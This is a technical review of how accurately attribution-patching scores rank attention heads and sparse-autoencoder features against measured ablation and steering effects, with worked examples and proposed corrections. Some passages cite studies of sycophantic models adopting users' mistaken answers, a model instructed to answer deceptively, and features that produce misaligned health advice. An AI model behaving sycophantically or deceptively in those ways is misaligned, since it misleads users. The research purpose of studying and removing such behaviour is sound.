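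Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used both averages in one experiment to remove weights that make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B adopt a user's mistaken answer. They scored each weight with the usual score for zero ablation. They took the signed mean over 512 responses in which the model gave in to the user, because they wanted the loss on those responses to rise. They took the mean of absolute values over 512 ordinary responses, because a change in either direction could disturb behaviour they wanted to keep. They protected the weights with the highest absolute averages and removed 1,000 of the others with the highest signed averages, ranked relative to other weights in the same matrix.

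The choice of examples also affects such a list. When Shapira and colleagues resampled the examples and repeated the selection, 70–85% of the 1,000 weights stayed the same.

Averaging over tokens raises the same choice between signed and absolute scores, but here the signed average, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing use, also corresponds to an intervention. Multiplied by the number of tokens, it is the first-order estimate of the effect of ablating the feature at every token in a single run. A sum of absolute scores doesn't estimate the effect of any one intervention.

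### When the change and the gradient vary together

A researcher who wants a signed average over prompts has to multiply before averaging. If g is the gradient and δ the change, then

mean(gδ) = mean(g) × mean(δ) + cov(g, δ)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the gradient and the change tend to be high on the same prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* calls it the edit-gradient covariance. It is zero for an intervention that makes the same change on every prompt, such as steering with a fixed vector, but ablation makes different changes because the feature's original value varies between prompts.

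Suppose an SAE feature has strength 10 on one of ten prompts and is off on the other nine. The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature is −0.05 on the prompt where it is active and 0.01 on the others. Zero ablation changes the feature by −10 on the active prompt, for a score of 0.50, and leaves it unchanged on the others, for a score of 0. The average score is 0.05, so the feature helps the model. But the average gradient is 0.004 and the average change is −1, so their product is −0.004, which suggests that the feature slightly hinders the model. The difference, 0.054, is the covariance between the gradient and the change across prompts.

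This is a particular risk for SAE features because most of them are rarely active. At a single token position, the size of the covariance relative to the product of the averages is

|correlation of g and δ| × (sd of g / |mean of g|) × (sd of δ / |mean of δ|)

where sd is the standard deviation. For a feature that always has the same strength when active, the last factor is 3 if the feature is active on one prompt in ten, and about 10 if it is active on one in a hundred.

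The study measured both terms for zero ablation in four language models, each with an SAE at one layer. It computed them within groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length.

| Model | Feature–task pairs | Covariance larger than the product of averages | Covariance reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 39% | 18% |
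| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 17% | 4% |

Mean ablation gave similar results, with sign reversals in 13–20% of pairs.

These percentages are probably imprecise, because each group had at most eleven prompts. The covariance was statistically distinguishable from zero for about half of the pairs in GPT-2, but for only about one in eight in the two Gemma models. The percentages also depend on how the features are chosen. The study chose these features using a statistical test of how well their activations predict the output. When it instead chose features with large regression coefficients from among those active at the final token on at least 10% of prompts, the covariance was the larger term in only 3–4% of cases in the Gemma models.

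Ordinary attribution patching includes the covariance because it multiplies gradient by change on each prompt before averaging. The error arises when someone saves storage by keeping only the average gradient and the average activation, or treats an average gradient as a measure of a feature's importance. In all four of the study's models, each prompt's gradient predicted the effect of ablating a single feature better than an average gradient did.

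### Removing several features at once

Everything so far concerns features changed one at a time. Even a perfect ranking of single features does not say which set of features would have the largest effect if removed together. If a researcher changes every feature in a set S, the effect to second order is

Δ(S) ≈ Σᵢ sᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The first two sums contain each feature's own score and second-order term. The third has one cross term for each pair of features. Hᵢⱼ is the block of the Hessian that describes how the gradient for feature i changes as feature j moves. If moving j doesn't change the gradient for i, their cross term is zero.

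Even small cross terms can add up to a large total, because 100 features form 4,950 pairs. Suppose each feature has a score of 0.01, for a predicted joint effect of 1.00. If the average cross term is −0.0001, which is 1% of a single score, the cross terms add up to −0.495 and cancel about half of the predicted effect.

The earlier bound on the total effect of a top-k list does not cover this, because it adds up the features' separate effects.

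Redundancy shows how badly a correct ranking can fail. Let a, b, c and d be the fractions of features A, B, C and D that an ablation removes, and suppose the loss rises by

ab + 0.3c + 0.2d

A and B are redundant, because the model needs only one of them. Removing either one alone has no effect, and both have a score of zero. C and D have scores of 0.3 and 0.2, which equal their effects. The scores therefore rank single features correctly, and the top two are C and D, which together raise the loss by 0.5 when removed. But removing A and B together raises the loss by 1.0, all of it from their cross term. Choosing features one at a time, each time taking the one with the largest additional effect, also selects C and D.

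The opposite happens when both features in a pair are necessary. If one feature supplies the query and another supplies the key in the earlier product, removing either one lowers the product by 180, and removing both also lowers it by 180. Both features rank highly, but once one is removed, removing the other has no further effect.

A researcher who inspects features individually can ignore cross terms, but may overlook redundant features like A and B. Checking every pair to find them is impractical, since two million features form about two trillion pairs.

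*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* also ablated whole sets of up to ten features. It found that interactions made up more than half of the remainder in only one of the four models, Gemma-2-9B.

For one Gemma-2-9B prompt, "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the summed scores for two sets of ten features wrongly predicted that removing either set would make "Italian" more likely. The predicted rises in log-probability were 0.176 and 0.316, in standardised units, but the log-probability fell by 0.142 and 0.066. Two features from these sets, ablated one at a time on the same prompt, had effects close to their scores. On two other prompts, the summed scores for both sets had the right sign and roughly the right size.

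### How attention hides redundant inputs

Edin and colleagues identify a common source of redundancy inside attention heads. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when one token loses its weight, the softmax shifts that weight to other tokens. If those tokens carry nearly the same information, the head's output hardly changes.

In their example, an attention head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, and outputs 1. Removing either of the first two tokens from the softmax moves all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

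The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let z be the model's output, wⱼ the attention weight on token j, aⱼ the dot product that determines it, and gⱼ the slope of z with respect to wⱼ. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Raising aⱼ takes weight from every other token k, which matters only if tokens j and k contribute different things. So the slope is small if all the tokens with substantial weights have similar slopes g, even if the head's output matters a lot.

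Real attention weights are never exactly zero, so removing one token still has some effect. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the same values, the output is 0.98. Removing either of the first two tokens lowers it by 0.019, but removing both lowers it by 0.98, about 25 times the sum of the separate effects.

Recomputing the softmax exactly corrects the attributions when attention is saturated, but it does not help here because the true effect of changing one key is tiny. Showing that the keys matter requires estimating the effect of removing them together, which Edin and colleagues designed their method to do. They report that this form of redundancy occurs on all inputs and in all the language models they tested.

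### Longer lists and opposite signs

Removing more of the top-ranked features can also reduce the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, where they told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They selected SAE features that ranked highly both by alignment with the probe and by the mean absolute gradient of the gap between the logits for "True" and "False".

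They removed these features cumulatively, in order of importance, and counted how often the model's answer changed. The share of changed answers rose to 0.31 with 96 features removed, then fell to 0.10 with all 126 removed. The model still gave confident answers at every stage, so a general breakdown of the model does not explain the fall.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the fall to the lowest-ranked features, which pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the others. Their ranking could not separate the two groups because it used absolute values. If they are right, additive scores that kept their signs could have predicted the fall. Interactions between features could also have contributed, and removing the last 30 features alone would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment doesn't directly test the Taylor score, because the ranking used the gradient without multiplying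 it by the change.

A signed ranking avoids this problem. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, one rule selects the k features whose signed scores add up to the sum with the largest absolute value. If there are at least k features of each sign, the rule selects either the k most positive or the k most negative scores, so it never mixes features whose estimated effects have opposite signs. Cross terms can still make the joint effect of the selected features smaller than the sum of their scores.

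The same issue arises when researchers prune weights. To first order, the effect of removing 1,000 weights together is the sum of their scores, but Shapira and colleagues write out what this omits:

½ Σ w²H_ww + ½ Σ_{w≠v} wvH_wv

The first sum covers the curvature for each weight alone, and the second covers the 499,500 pairs of weights. They point out that two weights with small scores may have a large joint effect, and that two with large scores may be partly redundant. They computed all scores on the original model and then removed the weights together, so no score accounted for the removal of the other weights.

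The 1,000 weights are only about one in ten million of those eligible, but Shapira and colleagues explain that the omitted terms could still be large, because the loss may curve sharply in the few directions that pruning changes. They therefore used the scores only to choose the weights, then removed those weights and measured the result. Both models became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken answer, including on new questions and with new wording. Choosing weights by their additive scores thus produced an effective set, though not necessarily the best set of 1,000.

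## How closely the two rankings agree in measurements

To compare the two rankings, researchers must measure the effect of every feature, which is the computation that attribution scores are meant to avoid. Published comparisons therefore tend to use small models, a few hundred components, or a few dozen prompts. Their results range from nearly perfect agreement to almost none. Some studies score one quantity and measure another, so part of this variation is unrelated to the Taylor approximation.

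### Edges in a small model

In an early check, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* scored edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. It measured the true effects of edges in a four-layer attention-only model completing a Python function's documentation. Each intervention replaced an edge's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt, and the output measure was a logit difference.

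The scores agreed only weakly with the effects. A straight line fitted to the scores explained 27% of the variance in the effects (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, and the study concluded from this that the scores make edges look about twice as important as they are.

The slope doesn't support this conclusion. A regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is √0.27 ≈ 0.52, so the effects' standard deviation was about 1.02 times the scores', which means the two were about equally spread out. A line predicting scores from effects would have a slope of about 0.51, and the same reasoning would then imply that scores understate the importance of edges by half. The low slope mostly reflects scatter, which is worse for a ranking than a uniform factor of two because a uniform factor would leave the order unchanged.

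Some edges had scores that were far too high. The edge with the highest score overall feeds the keys of an attention head, but corrupting it changed the logit difference only slightly. Moving this edge gradually towards its corrupted value made the effect rise and then level off. Several other outliers behaved the same way.

The same scores were good at recovering circuits that researchers had already found by hand. On two GPT-2 Small tasks, they separated circuit edges from other edges better than ACDC, an earlier method that measures effects directly. (On the documentation task, where the approximation was poor, the best version of ACDC did better.)

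Recovering a circuit is easier than ranking its edges, because it only requires sorting edges into two groups. On a name-completion task with GPT-2 Small, the scores of circuit edges had a standard deviation of 0.140, compared with 0.008 for the other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Because the groups differ this much, many edges can change rank within their group without changing the recovered circuit.

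### Attention heads

Zhang and Wang provide the most detailed comparison of rankings. They scored every attention head in four models and measured each head's effect on the log-probability of the correct token. The three tasks were name completion, factual recall, and completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the answer should be a later year. For name completion, the patch came from a prompt with the names swapped, and for the other two tasks it came from a prompt with one token replaced at random.

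The paper ranks heads by absolute score, averaged over prompts, and reports Kendall's tau and NDCG, a version of top-k overlap that penalises mistakes more heavily near the top of the list. The published NDCG values are consistent with counting a head as correct if it is among the k heads with the largest effects, so they can be converted back into counts of correct heads. The table gives those counts for k = 5, 10 and 20. The last two columns use single prompts instead of averaged scores. The error is the mean absolute error for the five heads with the largest effects, as a share of the range of effects.

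| Model and task | Heads | Tau | Correct in top 5, 10, 20 | Top-5 overlap, single prompts | Error, top five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 144 | 0.57 | 5, 10, 19 | 88% | 18% |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 144 | 0.69 | 5, 9, 18 | 70% | 44% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 384 | 0.35 | 5, 9, 18 | 82% | 22% |
| Pythia-410M, years | 384 | 0.58 | 5, 10, 18 | 74% | 36% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 384 | – | – | 31% | 69% |
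| Gemma-2-2B, names | 208 | 0.65 | 4, 10, 20 | 87% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 208 | 0.72 | 5, 7, 18 | 47% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 1,024 | 0.41 | 3, 9, 18 | 78% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 1,024 | – | – | 46% | 53% |

A tau of 0.35 means that the scores put about 68% of pairs in the right order, and a tau of 0.72 means about 86%. Neither figure is a good guide to accuracy at the top of the list. Pythia-410M on the name task has the lowest tau, but its top five are all correct.

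The averaged lists are much better than the lists for single prompts. For GPT-2 Small on the year task, 18 of the top 20 heads (90%) are correct after averaging, while the top-20 overlap for a single prompt is 49% on average. Averaging lets independent errors cancel, and it ranks heads that matter on every prompt above heads that matter on a few. The gap is also large on the factual task, where each prompt is about something different and the replaced token is random, so the important heads probably vary from prompt to prompt. The single-prompt figures are the relevant ones for a researcher who wants to explain one completion.

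Across the nine rows, single-prompt overlap falls almost steadily as the error for the top heads rises, but tau shows no such pattern. Among the seven rows with a tau, Gemma-2-2B on the factual task has both the highest tau and the largest error.

The error also depends on the intervention. For Gemma-2-2B's heads, Zhang and Wang found a median relative error of 7% when the patch came from a prompt with a random token replaced, 16% when it came from an unrelated prompt, and 18% for zero ablation. On the name task with GPT-2 Small, the error was 5% with an unrelated prompt and 13% with zero ablation. They did not publish rankings for each intervention, but agreement measured with small patches may overstate agreement under ablation.

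### A head that ranked 27th instead of seventh

The head mentioned earlier, with the reliability score of 1.32, is L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero). Zhang and Wang examined it on 50 prompts from the name-completion task. Its measured effect of 0.765 was the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but its attribution score of 0.174 ranked 27th.

The score is therefore 0.591 too low. The second-order term accounts for 0.230 of this, bringing the estimate to 0.404, and terms beyond second order account for the other 0.361. The second-order estimate is still only about half of the true effect, but it moves the head up to 12th. The reliability score correctly marked the attribution score as untrustworthy, but it suggested an error of 132% when the actual error was 340%.

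L4H11 was the only serious mistake near the top of this list. It had the seventh-largest effect but only the 27th-highest score, so someone patching heads in order of score would have had to patch 27 to include it. The overlap with the true ranking was 14 of the top 15, 19 of the top 20 and 25 of the top 26, and L4H11 was the missing head each time.

(These results can't come from the same data as the table's first row, which has a perfect top ten for the same model and task. With L4H11 in 27th place, the top-10 overlap can be at most nine, and for this experiment it was eight. The published figures don't explain the difference.)

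Zhang and Wang say that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads whose original output is large, because swapping the names changes that output a lot. They call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, one that detects repeated words, citing the diagonal pattern in its attention. This is weak evidence, since a head that always attends to the previous token also produces a diagonal. Whatever its role, L4H11 is early in the network, so much of its influence probably passes through the attention weights of later heads, where a first-order estimate can be very inaccurate.

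### SAE features

Marks and colleagues checked the approximation for SAE features in Pythia-70M, using 30 prompts that test subject–verb agreement across a relative clause. They plotted each feature's score at each token position against its exact effect. The scores were generally accurate, but too low for features in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. They gave no correlation or rank measure for the plots.

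An error confined to certain layers matters here because they apply one threshold to features from every layer. If the scores in the first layers are too low, early features will fall below the threshold even when the order within each layer is correct. They therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps for their main experiments, which greatly reduced the problem.

Zhang and Wang report much closer agreement for SAE features than for heads. They used public SAEs with 24,576 features at two layers of GPT-2 Small, again on 50 name-completion prompts, and kept features with an effect above 10⁻⁸. The correlation between scores and effects was 0.9999 for 2,476 features at layer 5 and 0.9996 for 2,500 at layer 9. (The second total is exactly 50 for each of 50 prompts, so these are probably feature–prompt pairs and not distinct features.)

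Single SAE features may behave more linearly than heads because removing one is a smaller change. An SAE splits the residual stream into dozens of active features, so removing one moves the activation much less than replacing the whole vector does. Replacing the whole vector gave a median error of 42% in the same model.

These are Pearson correlations, which a few large values can dominate, so they don't show that the ranking is equally good. Suppose five features have effects of 1.00, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and scores of 1.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The Pearson correlation is 0.999, but the scores reverse the order of the last four features, and tau is −0.2.

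With a correlation of 0.9996, the typical error is about 2.8% of the standard deviation of the effects. That is negligible for a feature whose effect is several times the standard deviation. But if a few large effects produce most of the spread, this error could exceed the effects of most features on the list. The top few places are probably right, but the features further down could be in any order. Kendall's tau or a top-100 overlap would show how well the rankings agree, but Zhang and Wang give neither for SAE features.

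### Signs of single ablations

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tested SAE features in four models by setting one feature at a time to zero at every token except the first. It counted how often the score matched the sign of the measured change in the answer's log-probability, leaving out ablations with no effect.

| Model | Score has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
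|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe is a linear regression that predicts the output from the feature's activation at the final token. Its figures are below 50% partly because it often predicts no change, which the study counts as a wrong sign.

In the 3% to 9% of ablations where the score had the wrong sign, the remainder was larger than the score. How much these errors damage a ranking depends on the size of the features' effects. If most of these features have tiny effects, as seems likely, a top-100 list would hardly change. This can't be determined from the count, which weights every ablation within a task equally, regardless of effect size.

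### How agreement changes with the size of the step

The same study also steered the models with one feature at a time, at the final token. This directly tests the claim that scores rank features correctly for small enough changes. Each feature gets an edit of a chosen size, so the first-order prediction depends only on the gradient along that feature's direction.

The prediction was almost exact for small steps. With steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of measured to predicted slope across 380 feature–task pairs was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted slope had the right sign for nearly all pairs. At five times that size, the measured slope differed from the prediction by more than half for most pairs.

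As the steps grew, the ranking failed before the signs did. For each task, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tested whether the feature with the largest predicted response also had the largest measured response. With small steps, it nearly always did. At the highest observed activation, it did in 4 of 6 tasks for GPT-2, 4 of 9 for each Gemma model and 4 of 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, or 16 of 28 in all. The best statistic based on activations alone picked out the right feature in 3 of 28.

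This test is easier than predicting an ablation. The measured slope is the difference between the effects of steering by the same amount in each direction, divided by twice the step size. The second-order term is the same in both directions, so it cancels, and the 12 failures must come from terms beyond second order. The earlier features A and B, with effects t − 0.6t² and 0.5t + 0.3t², would have measured slopes of exactly 1 and 0.5 at any step size, so A would always rank first, as it does by score. Yet fully ablating B has twice the effect of fully ablating A, so a ranking by ablation could fail more often.

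### OpenAI's two lists of 100

Dupre la Tour and Mossing report no comparison between their scores and measured changes in loss. They tested their 100 top-scoring features by steering in two experiments. One used the model trained to give inaccurate health information. The other used 148 pairs of good and bad completions and a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

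In each experiment, they also made a second list for comparison, containing the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate well-behaved one. They then steered with every feature from the two lists, either to suppress the behaviour in the misbehaving model or to produce it in the well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions.

In both experiments and both directions, the list based on scores contained more features that could change the behaviour, and those on the list changed it more on average. The same feature had the highest score in both experiments and was the strongest on either list at producing the bad behaviour. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% in one experiment and undesirable endorsements by 40% in the other. It was named the "provocative" feature because it seems to represent outraged and extreme language.

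This is good evidence that the scores find features that influence the behaviour, but it's only indirect evidence about the ranking by effect on loss. This is because the researcher chooses the size of the change in steering, while in mean ablation it depends on how active the feature is.

Suppose one feature has a slope of −0.02 and sits 3 units above its average, while another has a slope of −0.05 and sits 0.5 units above. Their scores for mean ablation are 0.06 and 0.025, so the first ranks higher for ablation. Adding 3 units of each direction would lower the loss by about 0.06 and 0.15, so the second is better for steering. Each ranking is correct for its own intervention, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the gradient for finding features to steer with.

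They also measured a different outcome. The score estimates the change in loss on a fixed completion, while GPT-5 graded new text written by the steered model. When they steered towards misbehaviour, they used a different model from the one they had scored. A feature could therefore be ranked correctly by its effect on loss and still have no effect in this test.

The comparison list is also a fairly weak baseline, since a difference in activation contains no information about the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* selected sets of up to ten features per task and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by score had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients, for every model and task. But in Gemma-2-2B, sets chosen by a more elaborate activation-based statistic, which accounts for dependence between features,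 had larger average effects than sets chosen by score.

### When the score and the effect concern different outputs

The weakest agreement for SAE features comes from Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used 116 features from an SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, on sentences from film reviews. They steered with each feature at the last token and measured how much this changed the gap between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful". The rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute effects was 0.20 to 0.28, depending on the method. When they kept the signs, the correlation was close to zero or slightly negative.

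The Taylor approximation can't explain most of this disagreement. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed the attributions for a separate probe, trained to predict a review's sentiment from the SAE features, but measured the effects of steering on the language model's output. One of their probes is linear, so its first-order attributions are exact, but the rank correlation for that probe was only 0.26. The probe and the language model use the features differently, and steering also makes a different change from the one the attributions describe.

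Their results show that inactive features can inflate the rank correlation in comparisons that use SAE features. Ablating a feature that is inactive on a sentence has no effect, so an attribution method can look accurate just by giving inactive features low values. For the linear probe, the average rank correlation on single sentences was 0.41 with inactive features included and 0.20 without them. For a probe with a hidden layer, it fell from 0.35 to 0.08. Zhang and Wang left out features with effects near zero, so inactive features can't explain the high correlations they report for SAE features.

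### An unstable reference

For SAE features, the measured effects that have so far served as the correct answer can depend on which SAE the researcher uses. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. They ranked features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, then checked whether the most important features of one SAE had a close match in another. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

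The cause is a few extremely large activations that language models produce at certain tokens. In the middle layers of the models tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream lies along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature that points along it, or with several features that point partly along it and cancel in other directions. The training objective doesn't favour any one solution, so each training run produces a different set of features.

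These features rank highly because ablating one of them breaks the cancellation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss. Removing a single feature from a GPT-2 SAE can raise the model's perplexity by 17%, a rise in loss of about 0.16.

The effects are real for each particular SAE, so even a perfect score would reproduce the same unstable list. High agreement between scores and effects therefore shows that the scores are accurate, but not that the top features would appear in another SAE trained on the same model. Over all features, more important ones were slightly more likely to have a match. The features without a match were a problem mainly at the top of the ranking, where researchers look.

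Not every model is affected. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features had a match in another SAE, compared with 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 6% in Qwen-2.5-7B. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output, the share rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Leaving features aligned with that direction out of the ranking had the same effect without retraining.

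## Ways to correct a ranking or check it

A researcher who distrusts a ranking can try to improve the scores or measure some of the effects directly. Activation patching measures one feature's exact effect with one forward pass. A correction that needs separate passes for every feature is therefore worth using only if those passes take less compute than patching, and several published corrections take more.

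### Integrated gradients

Suppose a researcher moves one feature gradually from x to x + δ and recomputes the later layers at every point. After a fraction t of the move, the loss is rising at the rate L′(x + tδ)δ, by the chain rule. Adding up this rate over the whole move gives the exact effect:

Δ = ∫₀¹ L′(x + tδ)δ dt

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it holds however curved the loss is. But it requires a loss without jumps, so integrated gradients can't recover an effect caused by a TopK SAE changing which features it selects.

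In practice, a researcher averages the gradient over a few points. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, give the formula for m equally spaced points, the last of which is the fully changed value:

Δ ≈ δ × (1/m) Σₖ L′(x + (k/m)δ), for k = 1, …, m

If the loss is quadratic, this formula gives s + (1 + 1/m)q, so ten points overstate the second-order term by 10%. Placing each point at the middle of its interval instead gives exactly s + q. Midpoints also work well under saturation. For the sigmoid whose input moved from 8 to 0, the first-order estimate of the drop was 0.0027, while ten midpoints give 0.4997, which matches the true drop to four decimal places.

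Integrating along each feature's own path corrects both the sizes and the order of the estimated effects, but it takes more than ten times as much compute as measuring those effects exactly with activation patching. With ten points per path, each feature needs ten forward and ten backward passes. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Activation patching needs only 1,024 forward passes for the same heads.

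### Moving all features together

Moving every feature at once takes much less compute, because m forward and backward passes then cover the whole model. Each feature's attribution is its change times its average gradient along this shared path. But the gradient for one feature now depends on how far the others have moved, so its attribution no longer measures the effect of changing that feature alone.

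In the earlier example with a redundant pair, A and B, the loss rises by ab + 0.3c + 0.2d, where the letters are the fractions removed of features A to D. Removing A alone has no effect, and integrating along A's own path correctly gives zero. On the shared path, the slope for A at fraction t is b = t, which averages 0.5. B also gets 0.5, so both rank above C and D, which have larger individual effects. For the product of a query and a key, the shared path instead understates the individual effects. Setting either one to zero lowers the product by 180, but the shared path assigns only 90 to each.

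The shared path divides among the features the effect of changing them all together, which suits a researcher who plans to remove many features at once, as circuit benchmarks do. Zhang and Wang compared circuits chosen with a shared path to circuits chosen by first-order scores on six model-task pairs from the MIB benchmark. The shared-path circuits recovered more of the model's performance in all six pairs, but matched the full model's behaviour more closely in only three.

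As a shortcut, Venhoff and colleagues average just two gradients, one from the original run and one from the run on the other prompt. They cite earlier evidence that this performs about as well as integrated gradients when the two prompts differ only in small, specific ways. All the features have changed in the second run, so the shortcut is a two-point version of the shared path. For A, the two slopes are 0 and 1, and their average is again 0.5.

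### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang correct each score by adding q = ½δᵀHδ. An activation with 1,000 entries has a Hessian with a million, but q requires only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. Two backward passes are enough to compute it:

1. Run the model forward, then backward to get the gradient g. Keep the record of operations, so that a further pass can differentiate g.
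2. Compute the single number g·δ, holding δ constant, and differentiate it with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ, because H contains the derivatives of g.
3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the score.

The corrected estimate s + q leaves out only Φ, the terms beyond second order. Φ therefore replaces the full remainder in the pairwise guarantee, and two features are sure to be in the right order if their corrected estimates differ by more than |Φᵢ| + |Φⱼ|. If Φ is larger than the original remainder, the correction can make the ranking worse.

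For example, suppose that removing a fraction t of a feature raises the loss by 1 − e⁻³ᵗ, so removing all of it raises the loss by 0.95. The score is 3, about three times the true effect, and q is −4.5. The correction changes the estimate to −1.5, which has the wrong sign. A feature with a linear effect of 0.5 correctly ranks below this one by score, but ranks above it after the correction.

The multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the Hessian at the start of each:

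Δ ≈ Σₖ [∇L(xₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(xₖ)δ/(2K²)], with xₖ = x + (k − 1)δ/K

Each step leaves an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³), so the total is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). In the example, five steps give 0.88.

Zhang and Wang present this as an alternative to integrated gradients that needs less compute, but integrated gradients has the better theoretical error bound. Under the same assumption, integrated gradients with K midpoints has an error of at most L₃‖δ‖³/(24K²), which is a quarter of the multi-step bound, and it takes half as many backward passes. Five midpoints give 0.94 in the example.

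### Smaller errors, but not always a better order

Zhang and Wang improve the ranking most clearly on the year-completion task. The table shows the average overlap with the true top 5 and top 10 heads on single prompts. GIM is a modified backward pass, described below.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, top 5 | GPT-2 Small, top 10 | Pythia-410M, top 5 | Pythia-410M, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order score | 70.1% | 51.7% | 76.0% | 63.4% |
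| Second-order, one step | 72.5% | 52.4% | 80.4% | 65.0% |
| Second-order, five steps | 83.2% | 59.4% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 73.0% | 52.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| GIM | 68.2% | 49.7% | 69.7% | 55.9% |

The gain from 70.1% to 83.2% comes from the five-step version, but a single step adds only 2.4 points. The five-step version's lead over integrated gradients is surprising, because both approximate the same integral. The two methods' errors for the top five heads on this task were 23% and 33%, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.18).

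For rankings averaged over prompts, one correction step changed Kendall's tau by at most 0.015 in the six model–task pairs that Zhang and Wang report. Their figures, converted into counts, show that the top five gained a correct head for Gemma-2-2B on names, kept the same number for GPT-2 on both tasks, and had fewer in the other three pairs. In two of those three, the top five lost a correct head even though the correction reduced the error. One was Pythia-410M on years, where the error fell from 36% to 26% and the number of correct heads fell from five to four.

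The worst case is Pythia-410M on name completion. A one-step correction more than doubled the error from its uncorrected 22%, and the number of top five heads identified correctly fell from five to three. A five-step correction reduced the error to 18%.

The remaining 18% error is puzzling because integrating along a head's own path should approach the measured effect as the number of points grows, but the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On factual recall, integrated gradients and the five-step correction agreed closely with each other, but both missed the measured effects by about 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M, so they were probably estimating something other than what was measured. Interactions between heads could cause the mismatch if the calculation moved several heads at once.

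### One Hessian-vector product for every feature

The cost of the second-order correction depends on whether one product can serve all features. Write Gᵢⱼ for δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, the interaction between features i and j. If a researcher stacks all the changes into one long vector and computes a single Hessian-vector product, the number for feature i is

Gᵢᵢ + Σ Gᵢⱼ, summed over every other feature j

The correction for changing feature i alone should include only Gᵢᵢ. The other terms in the joint product are the feature's interactions with other features. In the redundant example, G is 0 for A with itself and 1 for A with B, so the joint product raises A's score from 0 to 0.5. The shared path gives the same score, which is wrong for A's individual effect.

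Zhang and Wang describe both approaches. Their theory uses only the Gᵢᵢ terms, but they say the method scales to large models because one product covers all components, and they then extract "coordinate projections" of that product, which contain the interactions. Elsewhere they count compute per head, and they report that correcting only the heads with high reliability scores achieves 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. Skipping heads would save nothing with a joint product, so their accuracy figures probably come from separate products. The reported saving also seems to leave out the compute needed to choose the heads, because each reliability score requires that head's own q.

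Zhang and colleagues measured interactions among the attention heads of Qwen3-8B on name completion. For each head, they divided the square root of the sum of its squared interactions by the size of its own term. The median ratio was 5.8 with 32 heads and 77.2 with all 1,152. Unless the interactions happened to cancel, they would far outweigh the head's own term, which the correction needs, in a joint product.

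Multiplying each change by a random +1 or −1 can separate Gᵢᵢ from the interactions, which then average to zero over many products. However, for a typical head in the full set, reducing the noise to the size of Gᵢᵢ would take about 6,000 (77²) products, while measuring every head exactly takes 1,152 forward passes.

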